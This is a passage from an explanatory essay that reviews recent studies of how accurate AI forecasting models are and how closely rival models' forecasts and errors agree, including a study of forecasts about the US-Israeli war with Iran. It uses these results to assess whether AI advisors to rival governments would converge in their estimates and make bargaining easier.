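The two advisors don't exist yet, but researchers have measured how closely today's AI models agree when they forecast wars and elections. Models from rival companies often give similar forecasts without communicating, whereas the people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament remained far apart after months of argument. How much the models' similarity supports the convergence argument depends on its cause.

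### How accurate AI forecasters have become

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test. The top system came from the company Cassi AI, and the others included systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind systems, the figure was about 15%.

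ForecastBench has two types of question. Its software generates dataset questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, Cassi's system had become the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like judgement in some ways, because AI models have an obvious advantage at looking up data.

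Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts come from a single round in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from them to judge AI systems on newer questions. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for fall 2026. The evidence that AI systems match individual superforecasters is therefore fairly good, but it doesn't show that they match a team of them.

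Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, which would mean that their accuracy comes from the traders. In an earlier ForecastBench analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its instructions. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect proportion.)

*TimeSeek* (2026) compared ten models with a prediction market and found that the size of their errors correlated only weakly to moderately with the size of the market's, at 0.19 to 0.41. When Claude differed from the market by more than 20 percentage points on a question traders considered a toss-up, it beat the market 81% of the time. It did so only 20% of the time on questions traders considered nearly settled.

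Two advisors that copied the same public price would agree perfectly about a war. But the price would contain nothing that only one government knew, so their agreement wouldn't show that they had overcome the problem of secrets.

### How similar their errors are

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds and concludes that the three models act like "a single oracle with noise". The models were already old when the paper appeared, and all three were much less accurate than the Metaculus community.

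The 0.77 is less impressive than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. Both models face the same outcome, so their errors tend to correlate even if their forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses by choosing probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both people's errors, and each person's forecasts add 0.04. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. The comparison with human crowds is fair only if the human figures come from the same calculation on similar questions.

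For the bargaining model, the gap between two forecasts matters more than their correlation. Spiro's figures for accuracy, average bias and correlation imply a root-mean-square gap (an average that gives extra weight to large gaps) of about 25 points between GPT-4o and Claude, and about 29 between Gemini and either of the others. If war would cost the two sides 20% of the prize in total, a typical gap between these models would rule out a deal, provided each side's model gave that side better odds than the other side's model did.

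Other studies avoid the problem with Spiro's measure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and compared each pair only on questions both got wrong. On one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. On a larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

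More accurate models shared mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. This suggests two advisors would become more alike as they improved. But a strong model gets the easy questions right, so the ones it misses may have an especially tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key. Two strong models could then make the same mistake without reasoning in the same way.

Newer studies also find a lot of similarity:

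- *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven models on 104 football matches. Their forecasts, as opposed to their errors, had an average correlation of 0.94. Averaging the seven forecasts improved only slightly on a typical model, which implies a root-mean-square gap of roughly 6 to 11 points, depending on how the study defined its score.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme cases. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different ones.
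- *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) comes closest to testing for a common prior. It asked models how strongly various factors would predict outcomes in data sets on subjects such as diabetes. Over 34 estimates, the errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.96, though subtracting the same true value from both models' answers can raise this figure, as it does in Spiro's study.

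However, the models are not interchangeable. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, trained a formula to combine 15 models' forecasts and tested it on 94 questions that were resolved after all the models' training data ended. The formula was more accurate than any single model, which would be very unlikely if they all made the same errors. Douven also found that leading models seemed 35.8% better than small ones on the original question set but only 8.9% better on the new questions, probably because some models had already seen the answers to the old ones. Models that remember the same answers will also agree more closely on old questions than they would about the future.

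Separate training may explain some of the remaining differences. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, who work for a forecasting company, tested five models on 113 Metaculus questions in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts. The forecasts from Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more from this group's but were about as accurate. The researchers suggest that Grok's initial training may have been unusual, though they did not test this.

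### Relations between states and the war with Iran

Models agree closely about past relations between countries. Fan, Wo and Xiang (2026), in *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro find political events between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2024 and score them from −10 for extreme conflict to +10 for extreme cooperation. They then had GPT 5.4 and two Claude models repeat the work for 300 randomly chosen combinations of country pair and year, and these models' scores had a correlation of 0.88 with Gemini's. Two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.93, so changing the model made only slightly more difference than repeating the run. For five major relationships, including those of the United States with China and Russia, the correlation between models fell to 0.82. All these events had already happened, and the models could search the web for them.

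*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five AI models on a harder case, a live war. It covered the first days of the US-Israeli war with Iran, which began in February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The researchers chose 11 moments between February 27 and March 6 and wrote 42 questions with checkable answers. For each question, they gave every model the same public news articles from before the chosen moment. Three models were American (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small version of Gemini 3.1) and two were Chinese (Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5).

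A model's score on each question is the probability it gave to what actually happened, so a model that always said 50% would score 0.50. Overall, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63, Claude and Kimi 0.73, and Gemini and Qwen 0.75. Li and colleagues warn against treating these scores as a ranking, because some models gave more cautious estimates than others.

The difference between two models' scores on a question is also the gap between their forecasts. The last column of the table shows the average gap over every pair of models.

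| Subject of the questions | Average score | Average gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects | 0.79 | 11 points |
| Outbreak of the war | 0.74 | 12 points |
| Escalation and involvement of other countries | 0.67 | 16 points |
| Political signals and leadership | 0.67 | 18 points |

Across the 42 questions, two models' forecasts differed by 14 points on average. The root-mean-square gap was about 20 points, somewhat smaller than in Spiro's study. In about a fifth of the comparisons, the two models were more than 20 points apart. Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance or different readings of the questions, because each model answered only once and some questions were vague.

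The models were least accurate and furthest apart on questions about what leaders would do, which supports the earlier point that resolve is harder to judge than material power. For example, Claude put the chance that Britain would become directly involved at 18%, noting that it had no warships in the Gulf. Gemini put it at 65%, partly because opposition politicians were demanding that Britain join in. Both models had the same articles, so secret information didn't cause the 47-point gap.

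The models sometimes made the same mistake. All five gave at least a 66% chance that Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, but it had not done so when the researchers checked. Their forecasts on whether the United States would send ground forces were within 15 percentage points of each other, and none gave the actual outcome more than a 45% chance.

### Chinese and Western models, and different languages

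In the Iran study, a Chinese and an American model were 13 points apart on average, slightly less than the 16 points between two American models. This result and Kimi's similarity to GPT-5 and Gemini in Aitchison and colleagues' study suggest that a model's country of origin matters little when models receive the same information. But five models are a small sample, and China was not fighting in this war, so a test about Taiwan might turn out differently.

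Other studies compare Chinese and Western models on their judgements instead of their forecasts. In *Geopolitical Parallax* (2025), the two groups rated the quality of news articles. Their ratings of coverage of Palestine differed by only about 3 points out of 100 on average, but Western models rated that coverage 11 points more subjective.

The language of the question may matter more than the model's origin. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that answers to basic factual questions depended mainly on the language, while the pattern for military questions varied a lot from model to model. But *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that switching to French, Russian or Chinese seldom changed a model's position on disputes between countries.

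In the largest of these studies, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked three recent models (GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. The models favoured Ukraine in every language, but more strongly in Ukrainian than in Russian. On a scale from −100 (complete agreement with the Ukrainian side) to +100 (complete agreement with the Russian side), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin.

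The 25-point difference between Ukrainian and Russian comes from statements about blame and justification, not forecasts of who would win. Still, it shows that two governments could ask the same model the same question in their own languages and get noticeably different answers. An advisor could check for this by answering in several languages and comparing the results.

### Shared training and exchanged evidence

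Spiro suggests that the models make similar errors because they learned from the same public text, have similar designs and were trained in similar ways on human feedback. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on Metaculus overestimated and underestimated roughly the same kinds of question as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may therefore have absorbed common human mistakes, although the correlation is based on only five subject areas.

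Such agreement can disappear when each side gives its advisor its own secret information. In the earlier example of secret drone tests, two advisors both started at 50%, then moved to 80% and 20% after their sides' tests gave opposite results.

After exchanging estimates, both advisors went back to 50%, this time taking both sides' tests into account. Aumann's theorem is about advisors that have learned from each other's estimates in this way, but today's models mostly agree without such an exchange.

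Shared training still supports the convergence argument by making a common prior more likely. But it doesn't support the third step, which requires the estimates to become common knowledge. None of these studies gave two models different secret evidence and let them exchange forecasts. Researchers could do this with current models by dividing the news about a real crisis between them. That would test the argument better than another study in which every model reads the same articles.

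Rival governments would probably also train their advisors separately, on classified archives, military exercises and feedback from their own analysts. Results from the specially trained model in Aitchison and colleagues' study suggest that this could make the advisors' estimates differ more without making either advisor less accurate. But that model also started from a different base model, so the special training may not explain the whole difference.

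### Whether a shared error can still support a deal

Governments can still reach a deal when their advisors share an error, as in the earlier example of the missile defence. Suppose both advisors put A's chance of winning at 75% when the best available evidence would justify only 50%, and war would cost each side 10% of the prize. Both governments would then rather accept any division that gives A between 65% and 85% than fight, so they might settle on 75%. B would get 25%, although war would have been worth 40% to it on average.

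The deal may fail if one side discovers the error. If B learns from its advisor before the settlement that the true figure is 50%, B will give A at most 60% while A still demands at least 65%, so the more accurate forecast makes a deal impossible. If A learns of the error first, it lowers its minimum demand to 40%, and a deal becomes easier. The danger is greatest when the side hurt by the error discovers it and can't safely show the other side the evidence. If B discovers the error after a settlement, it could break the agreement.

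A bias that both advisors share can also push their estimates apart. Spiro's three models overestimated the chance of a yes answer by 11 points on average. Suppose each side truly has a 50% chance of winning, and each government asks its advisor, "Will we win?" If both advisors have this bias, A's advisor puts A's chance at 61%, while B's advisor puts B's chance at 61% and therefore A's at 39%. The 22-point gap is just large enough to rule out a deal when the total cost of war is 20% of the prize. The advisors could correct this error by estimating both sides' chances and checking that they add up to 100%, which a superintelligence would presumably do anyway.

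Matching errors about who gains by attacking first are more dangerous, because they can cause a war without disagreement. In the earlier first-strike example, A won 70% of the time if it attacked first and 40% if B did, so no division could keep both sides from attacking. Suppose both advisors believe those figures, but the true ones are 58% and 52%. If the advisors knew the true figures, any division that gave A between 48% and 62% would keep the peace. Their forecasts match exactly, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake.
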